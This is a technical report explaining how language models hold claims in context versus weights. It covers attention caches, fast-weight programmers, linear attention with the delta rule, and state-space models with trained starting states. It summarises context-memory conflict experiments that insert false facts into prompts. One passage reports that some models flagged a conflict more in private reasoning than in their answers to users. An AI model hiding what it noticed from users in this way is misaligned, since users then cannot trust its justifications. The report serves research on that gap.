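# Fast weights, recurrent state and test-time training: the boundary between context and weights in language models

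## Context, weights and belief: the terms and the question

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model writes an answer by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and running again. The probabilities depend on the context and the weights. The context is the text in the current session, including the question, any documents pasted in with it, and the model's own output so far. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusted until the model predicted a very large body of text well.

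People who study these models usually sort what a model "believes" by whether it came from the weights or the context. If a model answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland when nobody has mentioned Poland, the answer came from the weights. If it answers that a meeting starts at four because a pasted email gives that time, the answer came from the context. This sorting works well enough for the standard design but less well for a group of newer architectures and methods. Some of these turn the text being read into something that works like weights, while others train what used to be only a record of the text. Whether the two kinds of belief can still be distinguished in these newer systems depends on what exactly distinguished them in the standard design.

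### What a transformer does with a prompt

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

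Attention moves information between tokens. From the vector $x_t$ of the token at position $t$, three fixed matrices compute a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. The key serves as an address, the value as the content filed under that address, and the query as the address the token uses to read from the others. The output at position $t$ is an average of the values up to that point, in which better matches count for more:

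$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of a key, and the coefficients $a_{t,i}$ sum to one. A layer runs many of these computations in parallel, each called an attention head.

Because attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, a token's key and value never change once the model has computed them. Software therefore stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token, and reuses them for each new token instead of processing the whole text again. Above the first layer, a cache entry reflects more than its own token, because its key and value are computed from a vector that already includes information attention fetched from earlier tokens. The entries for a document's last sentence therefore carry traces of its first.

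The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on each token's vector $x$ separately. In its simplest form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$. The matrix $W_1$ compares the vector with thousands of patterns, the function $\sigma$ suppresses the weak matches, and $W_2$ adds a fixed vector for each pattern that matched. Research on how models recall facts has often suggested that these layers are involved, but the attention matrices are also weights, and training adjusts all of them together.

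Suppose the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. At the last position, attention can retrieve information cached at the token "London", which raises the probability of London. The weights can raise the probability of Warsaw. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran prompts of this kind through 31 open models and decoded the running vector after each layer. The two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Until then, contributions from the cache and the weights accumulated in the same vector.

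The matrices are slow weights, parameters that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Fast weights, an idea older than the transformer, are numbers that act as weights on later inputs but that the model rewrites while it reads a text. The ordinary cache makes these definitions slightly less clear, because the cached keys, stacked into a matrix $K$, multiply every later query much as $W_1$ multiplies every later vector.

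### Two ways of holding a claim

A parametric belief is a claim the model acts on with nothing about it in the context, because training put it in the weights. (*Parametric memory* is the more common phrase; *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) uses it for any knowledge stored in the weights.) An in-context belief is a claim the model acts on because the present context states or implies it. For example, a model whose training text gave Warsaw as Poland's capital shows a parametric belief when it answers "Warsaw" to the bare question. If the same model is given a gazetteer that lists London as the capital, it may show an in-context belief by answering "London" and sending a traveller there to see the Polish parliament. In a new session without the gazetteer, it answers "Warsaw" again.

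In this report, a model believes a claim if it acts on the claim consistently, across rephrasings of the question and across different uses of the claim. This behavioural definition does not presuppose a mind, and it leaves open whether belief requires anything more, which philosophers dispute. It does exclude mere repetition. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F. A model that believes this should give the figure when asked for it, and should also write it into the code for a smart oven when nobody has asked about cakes. The paper adds two further tests, whether the belief survives challenge and whether the model represents it internally as it represents true statements. This report leaves both out of the definition because a claim in the prompt and a claim in the weights might differ on exactly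 these tests, and including them would decide the comparison in advance.

How much consistency is enough? Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, set a strict bar for the factual case: a claim counts as the model's own only if the model sides with it under every variation of the prompt and also rejects the competing answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measure something more graded. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, forecasting the results of social science experiments) and put 16 different prompts to each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Their hypothesis was that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision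 $a_j$ they assumed

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. A higher $z$ can then only make the decision more likely. The authors estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, while small models did much worse. A sceptic can accept every number and still deny that the models believe anything, as the authors themselves concede. For the present purpose it is enough that the behavioural notion has measurable content.

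In the same experiments, the patient's record was in the context and the medical knowledge was in the weights, and $z$ reflects both. Smolin and Wilder therefore distinguish the *model*, a set of weights, from the *instance*, the weights plus a particular context. They also had two models each reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. The case and the weights were the same each time, so this part of the variation came from text the model had written itself, which was by then part of its context.

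### Setting a document against a trained answer

Researchers usually separate the two kinds of belief by making them disagree. In a context-memory conflict test, they first check what a model answers unaided, then put a contradicting text in the prompt and ask again. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a minimal example of such a text: "The capital of France is London."

In the first studies, models mostly gave their trained answers even when a document contradicted them. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traced much of this to incoherent documents. The older method swapped one name for another and left the rest of the text unchanged, so a document could call London the capital of the USA and still place the Washington Monument there. When Xie and colleagues instead had a language model write a coherent false passage and showed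 it as the only evidence, the models they tested mostly gave the passage's answer.

The study by Fouilhé and colleagues is a good recent example because it varies many conditions while keeping the facts fixed. They paired 218 countries with other countries' capitals, which gave 47,299 prompts, each with one false sentence and one question. The 31 models ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. On average, they favored the capital learned in training over the one in the prompt 30 percent of the time, and larger models tended to do so more often. In a test that covered capitals and five other kinds of fact, every model followed the context more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false sentence.

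With the question-and-answer format of the main experiment, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the trained capital in 0.0 percent of 2,000 prompts. When the prompt instead opened with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (and likewise for the other countries), it gave the trained capital in 95.0 percent. The weights and the false sentence were the same in both cases. By the standard of consistency across rephrasings, the model had no settled belief about the capital when the false sentence conflicted with its training. Both claims were available to it, and which one it gave depended on the phrasing. These were bare text-completion prompts with replies of at most ten tokens, so the size of the swing may not carry over to ordinary chat.

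Large commercial models can also be influenced by context they are told to ignore, though the results depend on the set-up. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and to treat the accompanying passage as a distraction. Its accuracy was 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent when the contradiction was plausible. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found instructions far more effective. Five models almost always followed the document when told to use only the document, but did so in 6 to 71 percent of cases when told to use their own knowledge, with GPT-5.5 at the low end. However, his test was easier than one with a full, plausible passage and no warning, because his document was a single sentence and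 his prompt said it might contain errors. He also used only 100 questions.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, only on questions that all five had answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time without a document. When given a document that contradicted the correct answer, the models gave the document's answer more often than not on most of the question sets, and only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Three of the models flagged the conflict noticeably more often in their private reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. A model that gives the document's answer may therefore still retain the claim it learned in training, and that claim may still affect its reasoning.

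A conflict test measures which of two conflicting claims determines a model's output. The experimenter can attribute that claim to the context or to the weights only because they know that the false claim was in the prompt and the true one was in the training data. When reading a text also changes something that functions as a weight, knowing where a claim was introduced is no longer enough to make that attribution.

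### Why one line may not be enough

In the standard design the bookkeeping is easy, because several properties line up on each side.

| Property | Claim in the context | Claim in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Place of storage | KV cache | Weight matrices, spread over many numbers |
| Writing procedure | One pass over the text, with every weight unchanged | Gradient descent: many small corrections to the weights, each reducing the prediction error |
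| Duration | The session | Until someone retrains or edits the model |
| Users affected | Whoever is in that session | Everyone who uses the model |
| Removal | Delete the sentence and process the text again | No single place to delete; an edit may disturb other claims |

The properties in these rows don't have to go together. A company can place the same instructions at the start of every customer's prompt, compute their cache entries once and reuse them for months, so a claim in the context can reach as many people and last as long as a trained one. An adapter, a small low-rank change added to a frozen weight matrix, is part of the weights, but a company can use it for one customer and remove it in a moment. A program can take gradient steps on a document while processing it and discard the altered weights at the end. The distinction in the last row is also less firm than it looks, because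 later cache entries contain information from earlier tokens. Deleting only the entries for "London" leaves some of the claim behind, and removing it completely requires recomputing every entry after them.

"Context or weights?" thus bundles together several questions that can have different answers. Five of them apply to each of six designs and methods that blur the line, from linear attention to documents compiled into a cache or an adapter:

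1. **Where does the system write the claim?** The candidates include the slow weights, a cache, a fixed-size state that the model carries from token to token, fast weights and an attached adapter.
2. **What procedure writes it?** It might be a fixed formula applied at each token, or gradient descent on some objective. If it is gradient descent, the objective matters, since a procedure can train a model to predict the text or to answer questions about it.
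3. **Does one written state serve every later query?** The matrices of a trained model are the same whatever the user asks next. A change that someone has to work out afresh for each query may be a correct description of what the model computes without being anything the model stores.
4. **How long does the claim last, and who shares it?** A state can vanish with the document or persist on disk, and it can belong to one session or load into thousands.
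5. **Can someone remove this one claim and leave the rest alone?** Throwing away a whole state is usually easy. Taking a single sentence's contribution out of a state that has mixed it with everything else is a different operation, and some designs may not allow it at all.

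## Linear attention: a memory of the text that is also a weight matrix

Linear attention is ordinary attention with the softmax removed or replaced. The softmax is the exponential and division that turn the matches between a query and the keys into coefficients. Without it, a layer can combine the keys and values of all the tokens so far into one fixed-size matrix, instead of storing them separately, and multiply each new query by that matrix. The matrix is therefore both a record of the text and a set of weights. This idea came from research on weights, decades before the first transformer.

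### Networks with fast and slow weights

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection in a small neural network two weights and used their sum. The slow weight changed gradually and held long-term knowledge. The fast weight changed quickly and decayed by 1 percent after each update. They trained the network on 100 random pairings of input and output patterns until the slow weights held all of them. Training it on 5 new pairings then damaged the old ones. When they briefly rehearsed some of the old pairings, the others improved almost as much, even if the rehearsal covered only 10 of the 100. The fast weights had temporarily cancelled the damage, and once they decayed, the new pairings returned. Hinton and Plaut called this overlay of fast weights "a temporary context".

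Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that the same gradient descent trained both sets of weights in that network, only at different rates. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, proposed instead that one network should learn to write the weights of another. At each step, a slow network receives the current input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network. In one of his experiments, a simulated driver parks in one of three slots, does other things for a while, and later has to find the car. The fast network had a single input, which stood for the question "WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?", and one output for each slot. Within 6,000 time steps, the slow network learned to strengthen the connection from the question to the correct slot each time the driver parked, so that a weight stored the car's current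 location. Schmidhuber argued for this design, both here and in *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), on the grounds that a network has many more weights than units and one weight may be enough to hold a piece of temporary information.

The slow network in the parking experiment had a separate output for every fast weight, which becomes impractical in a large network. Schmidhuber proposed that the slow network instead produce two short lists of numbers, and that each fast weight change by the product of one number from each list. Linear attention uses the same update.

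Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, made the link to attention explicit. They worked with a recurrent network, which carries a vector of activity $h$ from one step to the next, and added a matrix that stores recent values of $h$:

$$A(t) = \lambda A(t-1) + \eta\, h(t)\, h(t)^\top$$

Here $\lambda$ is a decay rate just below one and $\eta$ sets the strength of each write. They showed that multiplying the present vector by $A$ gives the same result as adding up all the past vectors, each weighted by how closely it matches the present one and how recent it is. In their simulations they often stored the past vectors instead of building the matrix, since this took less computation for short sequences.

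One of their tests used strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the correct answer is 9, the digit that followed the letter c. With 20 recurrent units, the network with fast weights got 1.81 percent of the answers wrong, against 60.81 percent for an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time. With 100 units, neither network made errors, so the fast weights helped mainly when the activity vector was too small to hold the pairs.

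### From a list of tokens to a matrix

The derivation for a transformer takes a few lines. Remove the exponential, the division and the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$ from the attention formula, and the output at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\, (k_i \cdot q_t).$$

The match $k_i \cdot q_t$ is a single number, which one can also write as the matrix product $k_i^\top q_t$. Matrix multiplication allows the brackets to move, so $v_i (k_i^\top q_t) = (v_i k_i^\top)\, q_t$. The term $v_i k_i^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the $r$-th number of the value times the $c$-th number of the key. The query is the same in every term and can therefore come out of the sum:

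$$o_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t = W_t\, q_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

For any text and any query, the matrix $W_t$ gives exactly the same output as the list of keys and values, but its size is fixed. If each key and each value has 64 numbers, the matrix always holds 4,096 numbers, while the list holds 128,000 after a thousand tokens and keeps growing.

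In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) found that these equations are equivalent to the networks of the early 1990s, apart from normalisation. The matrices $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$ are the slow network, and $W_t$ is the fast one. Training adjusts only the slow matrices, which determine what the layer writes to $W_t$ for a given token. The fast network here is a single matrix, but Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*, also built versions with several fast layers.

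Some linear transformers keep the averaging that the softmax provided. They pass keys and queries through a function $\phi$ with positive outputs and maintain a second running sum, $z_t = \sum_{i \le t} \phi(k_i)$. The output becomes

$$o_t = \frac{W_t\, \phi(q_t)}{z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top.$$

The memory still has a fixed size, because both quantities are sums.

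The same regrouping fails for softmax attention because the query sits inside the exponential. Expanding the exponential shows how far one can get:

$$\exp(k_i \cdot q) = 1 + (k_i \cdot q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(k_i \cdot q)^2 + \dots$$

Each term on the right splits into a part that depends on the key and a part that depends on the query, so a layer could keep one array of sums for every power. But the series never ends, and no finite set of features matches the exponential exactly. For $n$ different keys, the $n$ functions $\exp(k_i \cdot q)$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An exact version would therefore need at least $n$ features, and $n$ has no upper limit. Some methods approximate the exponential with randomly chosen features, but as Schlag and colleagues note, the match becomes exact only with infinitely many.

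Irie and Gershman conclude from this that the ordinary cache's growing list is worth keeping because the softmax lets a query pick one entry sharply out of a large set. A layer that kept the whole list but compared queries with keys linearly could do no more than a layer with the fixed matrix.

### The primal and dual forms

The equivalence also works in the other direction. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, applied it to ordinary linear layers, the kind that make up most of any neural network. Suppose gradient descent trains such a layer on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$. At step $t$ the training procedure computes an error signal $e_t$, which is the direction in which the layer's output should have moved, scaled by the learning rate. It then adds $e_t x_t^\top$ to the weights. After $T$ steps, with $W_0$ now standing for the random weights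 at the start of training,

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t x_t^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W x = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\, (x_t \cdot x).$$

The second equation describes attention without a softmax. The training inputs are the keys, the error signals are the values, and the new input $x$ is the query. The version with a single matrix is called the primal form, and the version with a list is called the dual form. The mathematics dates back to 1960s work on the perceptron, an early neural network. Irie and colleagues' contribution was to record the inputs during training and examine the attention directly.

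They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 97 percent accuracy and stored the 384,000 inputs that each layer had received. For each test image, they then added up the attention on the training examples of each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the largest total matched the network's answer 84.7 percent of the time when the answer was right and 60.1 percent when it was wrong. They also tested a small language model on a sentence about a warship's "principal role", and the training passages with the highest attention were about other warships. A similarly structured sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among the top matches.

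They also tested forgetting by training the network on pictures of clothing after the digits. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 percent. It now classified one handwritten 1 as a 3, the clothing set's label for dresses, because so much of the attention went to the stored dresses. The dual form still contained all the digit examples, and ignoring the clothing entries would have restored the earlier accuracy. Accuracy fell because the two sets interfered with each other when the network combined them.

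The method requires recording the inputs during training, so it can't explain a model that already exists, and the storage grows with every example. Ignoring everything in the list after a certain point gives back the weights as they were then. But each error signal depends on the weights at that moment, and therefore on all the earlier examples, so deleting one example from the middle does not, in general, give the weights that training without it would have produced.

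The two forms show that we can't tell context from weights by the form of the computation. Each layer stores what the model learned about Warsaw in training as a sum over past training inputs. When a linear transformer reads about London in its prompt, it adds to a weight matrix. The practical difference is whether the list of inputs is kept along with the sum. Developers keep the sum and discard the list of training inputs. A standard transformer keeps its list of keys and values, while a linear transformer keeps only the sum. Many different lists have the same sum, so no one can recover the entries from the matrix alone.

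### The delta rule

The update $W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ can only add. If a text says one thing and later corrects it, the layer adds the correction to the error. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced it with a version of the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960 as a way of training networks:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\, (v_t - W_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top$$

The layer first multiplies the old matrix by the new key, which gives the value now stored there. It subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference, scaled by a strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. The layer computes $\beta_t$ from the current token with another small slow matrix, so training determines which tokens overwrite and which barely leave a mark. If the key has length one, reading with it immediately afterwards gives

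$$W_t k_t = (1 - \beta_t)\, W_{t-1} k_t + \beta_t v_t,$$

a mixture of the old and new values. With $\beta_t = 1$ the new value replaces the old one completely.

The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent on the error $\ell(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_t - W k_t \rVert^2$, which is half the squared distance between the value and the matrix's output for the key. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $-(v_t - W k_t)\, k_t^\top$, so a descent step from $W_{t-1}$ with step size $\beta_t$ gives exactly the update above. A linear transformer with the delta rule therefore learns in two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the slow matrices until the model predicts text well. The inner loop runs while the model processes text, and takes one gradient step per token to bring the output of $W$ for each key closer to the right value.

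Like the delta rule, the additive rule is a gradient step, so we cannot call one learning and the other only storage on that basis. Irie and Gershman show that the additive rule reduces $-v_t^\top W k_t$, which falls as the matrix's output for the key grows in the direction of the value. This quantity has no minimum, so the rule keeps adding even when the matrix already returns the correct value. The delta rule stops writing at that point because its objective, the squared error, is at its minimum. Knowing that a layer writes by gradient descent is therefore not very informative without knowing the objective. In both cases the target $v_t$ is a vector that the slow matrices compute from the token, and neither rule directly optimizes next-word prediction.

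### A corrected claim, worked through

Suppose an email says that a meeting starts at two, and a later message moves it to five. For simplicity, assume that a single attention head stores the hour as one number and that both sentences produce the key $(1, 0)$. The matrix $W$ is then a single row of two numbers, initially $(0, 0)$. A question about the meeting produces the query $(1, 0)$.

| Method | Memory after the first message | Memory after the second message | Answer to the query |
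|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | $(2, 0)$ | $(7, 0)$ | 7 |
| Additive rule with averaging | $(2, 0)$ and a total weight of 1 | $(7, 0)$ and a total weight of 2 | 3.5 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(5, 0)$ | 5 |
| Softmax attention, equal scores | One entry: 2 | Two entries: 2 and 5 | 3.5 |

The additive rule gives seven, a time that appears in neither message. To change the stored 2 to a 5, the layer would have had to add 3, which it could only have computed by first reading the 2. The sources also can't be recovered from the matrix, because $(7, 0)$ could have come from 2 and 5, from 3 and 4, or from a single message with the time seven.

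With the delta rule, the answer is correct, and the matrix $(5, 0)$ is the same one the layer would hold if the first message had never existed. This is the best result in the table for revising a claim. But the matrix contains no record that an earlier message gave a different time, so if the second message was a forgery, nobody could recover the original time from the matrix.

Softmax attention also returns the wrong answer, 3.5, but both entries remain in the cache. In a real text the two keys would differ, because the sentences use different words and appear at different positions. A question about the current time could then match the later entry, and a question about the original time could match the earlier one. The attention coefficients, here one half each, also show how much each entry contributed to the answer. Linear attention with averaging gives the same 3.5 but keeps only the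 two totals, so we can't tell from a system's answer whether it still has a record of the individual claims.

In real layers, the strength $\beta$ is seldom exactly 1, and a first message that one head has overwritten may survive in other heads or layers. Keys also overlap, which causes a different error. Suppose the layer stores 2 under the key $(1, 0)$ and then an unrelated 5 under $(0.6, 0.8)$. With the delta rule and $\beta = 1$, the matrix becomes $(4.28, 3.04)$. The second key correctly returns 5, but the first now returns 4.28 instead of 2. The additive rule does worse, returning 5 for the first key and 6.2 for the second. The delta rule guarantees the correct value only for the most recent write, and each write can change the value returned for any earlier key that is not perpendicular to the new one.

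### How much the matrix can hold

Overlap between keys also limits capacity. At most $d$ keys can be mutually perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, so a layer that stores more than $d$ unrelated associations has to mix some of them. Schlag and colleagues tested this in 2021 by giving small models a list of random key-value pairs and then asking for the value of one key. With 64-dimensional keys, basic linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Softmax attention did better than every linear version, although it too had trouble converging fully with more than 500 keys.

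A second test used 40 pairs but only 20 different keys, so many keys received a new value partway through, and the correct answer was the latest value. The delta rule solved the task, but the additive rule failed. Since the memory had room for all 20 keys, the difference came from the delta rule's ability to overwrite old values.

The same pattern appeared when they trained language models on Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Among models of about 40 million parameters that saw 256 words at a time, a standard transformer scored 34.1, linear attention with the additive rule 38.3, and linear attention with the delta rule 35.5. They then trained models of about 90 million parameters and carried the matrix over from one stretch of text to the next. The additive model failed, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta model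 scored 29.4. For comparison they trained Transformer-XL, which keeps a cache of earlier text. It scored 25.5 with a cache about 48 times as large as the delta model's memory, but 65.5 with a cache the same size as that memory. A long list of separate entries thus gave the best predictions, but the matrix was far better when storage was small and fixed.

These models were small by present standards, so their results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. But Irie and Gershman show that several later designs, including Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, still use the additive or the delta update rule, with a decay factor that shrinks the old matrix before each write.

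### The five questions applied to linear attention

Linear attention writes a claim into fast weights, one matrix for each attention head in each layer, and leaves the slow weights unchanged. Every write can change every entry in a matrix, so the claim has no location of its own within it.

A fixed formula updates the memory once per token. Under either rule, the update amounts to a gradient step on an objective that depends partly on the slow weights, because they produce the keys and values.

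After the model has read a document, $W_t$ is the same matrix whatever the user asks next, and the layer's output for any query vector $q$ is $W_t q$. This makes $W_t$ more like a trained weight matrix than a softmax cache is, since no fixed matrix can reproduce what softmax attention returns for all queries. The resemblance ends when the next token arrives, because the layer writes the user's question into the matrix too.

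Normally the claim lasts for one session and belongs to whoever is in it, since $W$ starts at zero for each new text. By the definitions given earlier it is an in-context belief, even though a weight matrix holds it. Nothing in the mathematics requires the reset, however. A program could save the matrix after one document and load it for a thousand other users. The model would then act on a claim that appears nowhere in their sessions, although no training run had put it there, and neither definition fits that case well. (Designers can also train the starting state itself, which is a further step.)

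Whether someone can remove a single claim depends on the rule and on what they have kept. With the additive rule, anyone who knows the key and value that a token produced can subtract $v k^\top$, which leaves everything else in that matrix untouched. With the delta rule, later tokens have altered the contribution. Rearranging the update shows how:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

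Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If keys have length one, each new write removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of whatever the matrix stored along the new key. In the meeting example, the 2 lay entirely along that key and $\beta$ was 1, so the write removed all of it. Subtracting an earlier token from a delta-rule matrix therefore requires what that token wrote and the keys and write strengths of all the tokens that followed.

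Even a perfect subtraction of the sentence from one layer leaves traces of it in the layers above, as deleting entries from a KV cache does. In both cases, the reliable remedy is to reprocess the text without the sentence. That takes one pass over the document, whereas removing a claim from the slow weights by the same method would mean retraining the model without it.

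## State-space models: a starting state that can be trained

State-space models work much like linear attention, but they also scale down the old matrix as they process each token. The name comes from control theory, where a system's state is a set of numbers that summarises its past inputs. In a language model, this state is the recurrent state, a fixed-size array that a layer carries from token to token. It is normally zero before the first token, but several research groups have trained its starting value by gradient descent, so the array can hold information from training as well as from the context.

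### Decay, write, read

For each token, a layer of this kind decays the old state, writes something new and reads out a result. In Mamba-2, a widely used design whose equations *StateX* (2025) sets out, each head computes

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \exp(-\Delta_t e^{A}),$$

plus a term that passes the current value straight to the output. The state $S_t$ is the fast-weight matrix $W_t$ of linear attention under another name. The layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token, while $A$ is a number that training fixes for each head. Since $\Delta_t$ appears in both the write and the decay, a token that writes strongly also makes the head forget more of what came before.

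By position $t$, the contribution of an earlier token $i$ has been multiplied by $\alpha_{i+1} \cdots \alpha_t$. If $\alpha$ is 0.99 at every token, 37 percent of the contribution is left after 100 tokens and about 0.004 percent after 1,000. If $\alpha$ is 0.999, 37 percent is left after 1,000 tokens. A claim can therefore fade from a head's state even if nothing in the text contradicts it, although heads with slower decay may still hold it.

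Decay is a poor way to correct a claim. In the earlier example of a meeting moved from two to five, a state that shrinks by half between the two messages ends up with $1 + 5 = 6$. Complete decay would give the right answer, but it would also erase every other claim in the head. Gated DeltaNet therefore combines decay with the delta rule, as Young (2026), in *S0 Tuning*, writes it:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

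The bracketed term removes only what the state holds along the new key, while $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole state. RWKV-7, a third design, removes content in a similarly targeted way but uses a separate decay rate for each column of the state.

Companies now release large models with such layers, usually mixed with ordinary attention. Model cards from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, list 32 layers for Qwen3.5-4B and 60 for the 397-billion-parameter version, both in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. The Chinese company Moonshot reports that its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is built on Kimi Delta Attention (Kimi, 2026), a form of linear attention from *Kimi Linear* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers out of 93. Falcon-H1 runs attention heads and Mamba-2 heads side by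 side in every layer. In all these hybrids, a claim in the prompt enters both the recurrent states and the KV caches of the attention heads.

### Training the starting state

Because the update is linear in the old state, the final state of a Gated DeltaNet layer splits into two parts:

$$S_T = S_0\, G_1 G_2 \cdots G_T + (\text{what the } T \text{ tokens wrote}), \qquad G_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

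Here $S_0$ is the state before the first token. It could come from reading an earlier document or from a training run. In both cases the formula is the same, and later tokens weaken and overwrite $S_0$.

*State-offset Tuning* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) explains why prefix-tuning, a popular method for adapting transformers, works badly in state-space models. Prefix-tuning trains a few artificial token vectors and places them before the prompt. In a transformer, every later token can attend to them through the cache, but in a state-space layer they can only change the state from which the real text starts. Training that state directly can therefore achieve everything a prefix can. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, a Mamba model scored 39.7 percent with prefix-tuning, 51.8 percent with a trained starting state and 56.3 percent with LoRA, the low-rank adapter.

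Kang and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to decay. To address it, they trained an offset and added it to the state every time the layer reads, which raised the score to 57.4. For a matrix state, this amounts to $o_t = (S_t + S')\,q_t$. The offset $S'$ is another slow weight matrix, which no text can fade or overwrite, whereas a trained $S_0$ is held in the same array that the text updates.

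*State Tuning* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2025) applies the idea to RWKV-7, keeping the pretrained weights fixed and optimising the state for a task. In one variant, a larger model guides several gradient steps on the state at each generated token. The paper reports large gains, but according to a footnote, only the baseline results are valid, so it provides no evidence that the method works.

Young's study has more complete results. He froze every weight of Qwen3.5-4B and trained one starting state for each of its 24 recurrent layers. Each state has 32 heads, and each head has a 128-by-128 matrix, so the states total 12.6 million numbers, or 0.3 percent of the model. For training data, Young had the model attempt the first 80 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and kept about 48 solutions that passed the tests. He then used gradient descent to adjust the starting states so that those solutions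 became more likely, with a penalty on large values. This took 20 steps and about three minutes on one graphics card. He tested the result on the other 84 problems and repeated the procedure on FalconH1-7B.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B, problems solved | FalconH1-7B, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| LoRA, best setting | 61.5% | 71.4% |
| Trained starting state | 72.2% | 71.8% |
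| Trained offset at every token | 74.8% | Not tested |

The Qwen figures are averages of ten training runs, and the Falcon figures are averages of three. The starting state's advantage over LoRA on Qwen is less clear than it looks, because LoRA changed only the eight attention layers in that model. On Falcon, LoRA also changed the recurrent pathway, and the two methods tied. Young tested whether the starting state did better only because it had more trainable parameters. A LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters lowered Qwen's score by 15.5 points, which he attributes to overfitting on so few examples. He also tried prefix-tuning on a pure transformer, and it lowered the score by 13.9 points, but that was a different, older model.

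The trained starting state seems mostly to have brought out an ability the weights already held. The model had written all the training solutions itself, so they contained nothing it could not already produce. Ten solutions were enough for a gain of about 25 points, although the results then varied more between runs. Young had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. This hurt the 9-billion-parameter Qwen so much that it solved only 32.1 percent of the problems without a trained state, fewer than the 4-billion version. Training the starting state raised that to 76.1 percent. The gains on two mathematics benchmarks were 4.8 and 2.8 points, and there was no gain on Spider. Young did not try to teach a model a new fact, so his results don't show whether a trained starting state can make a model believe one.

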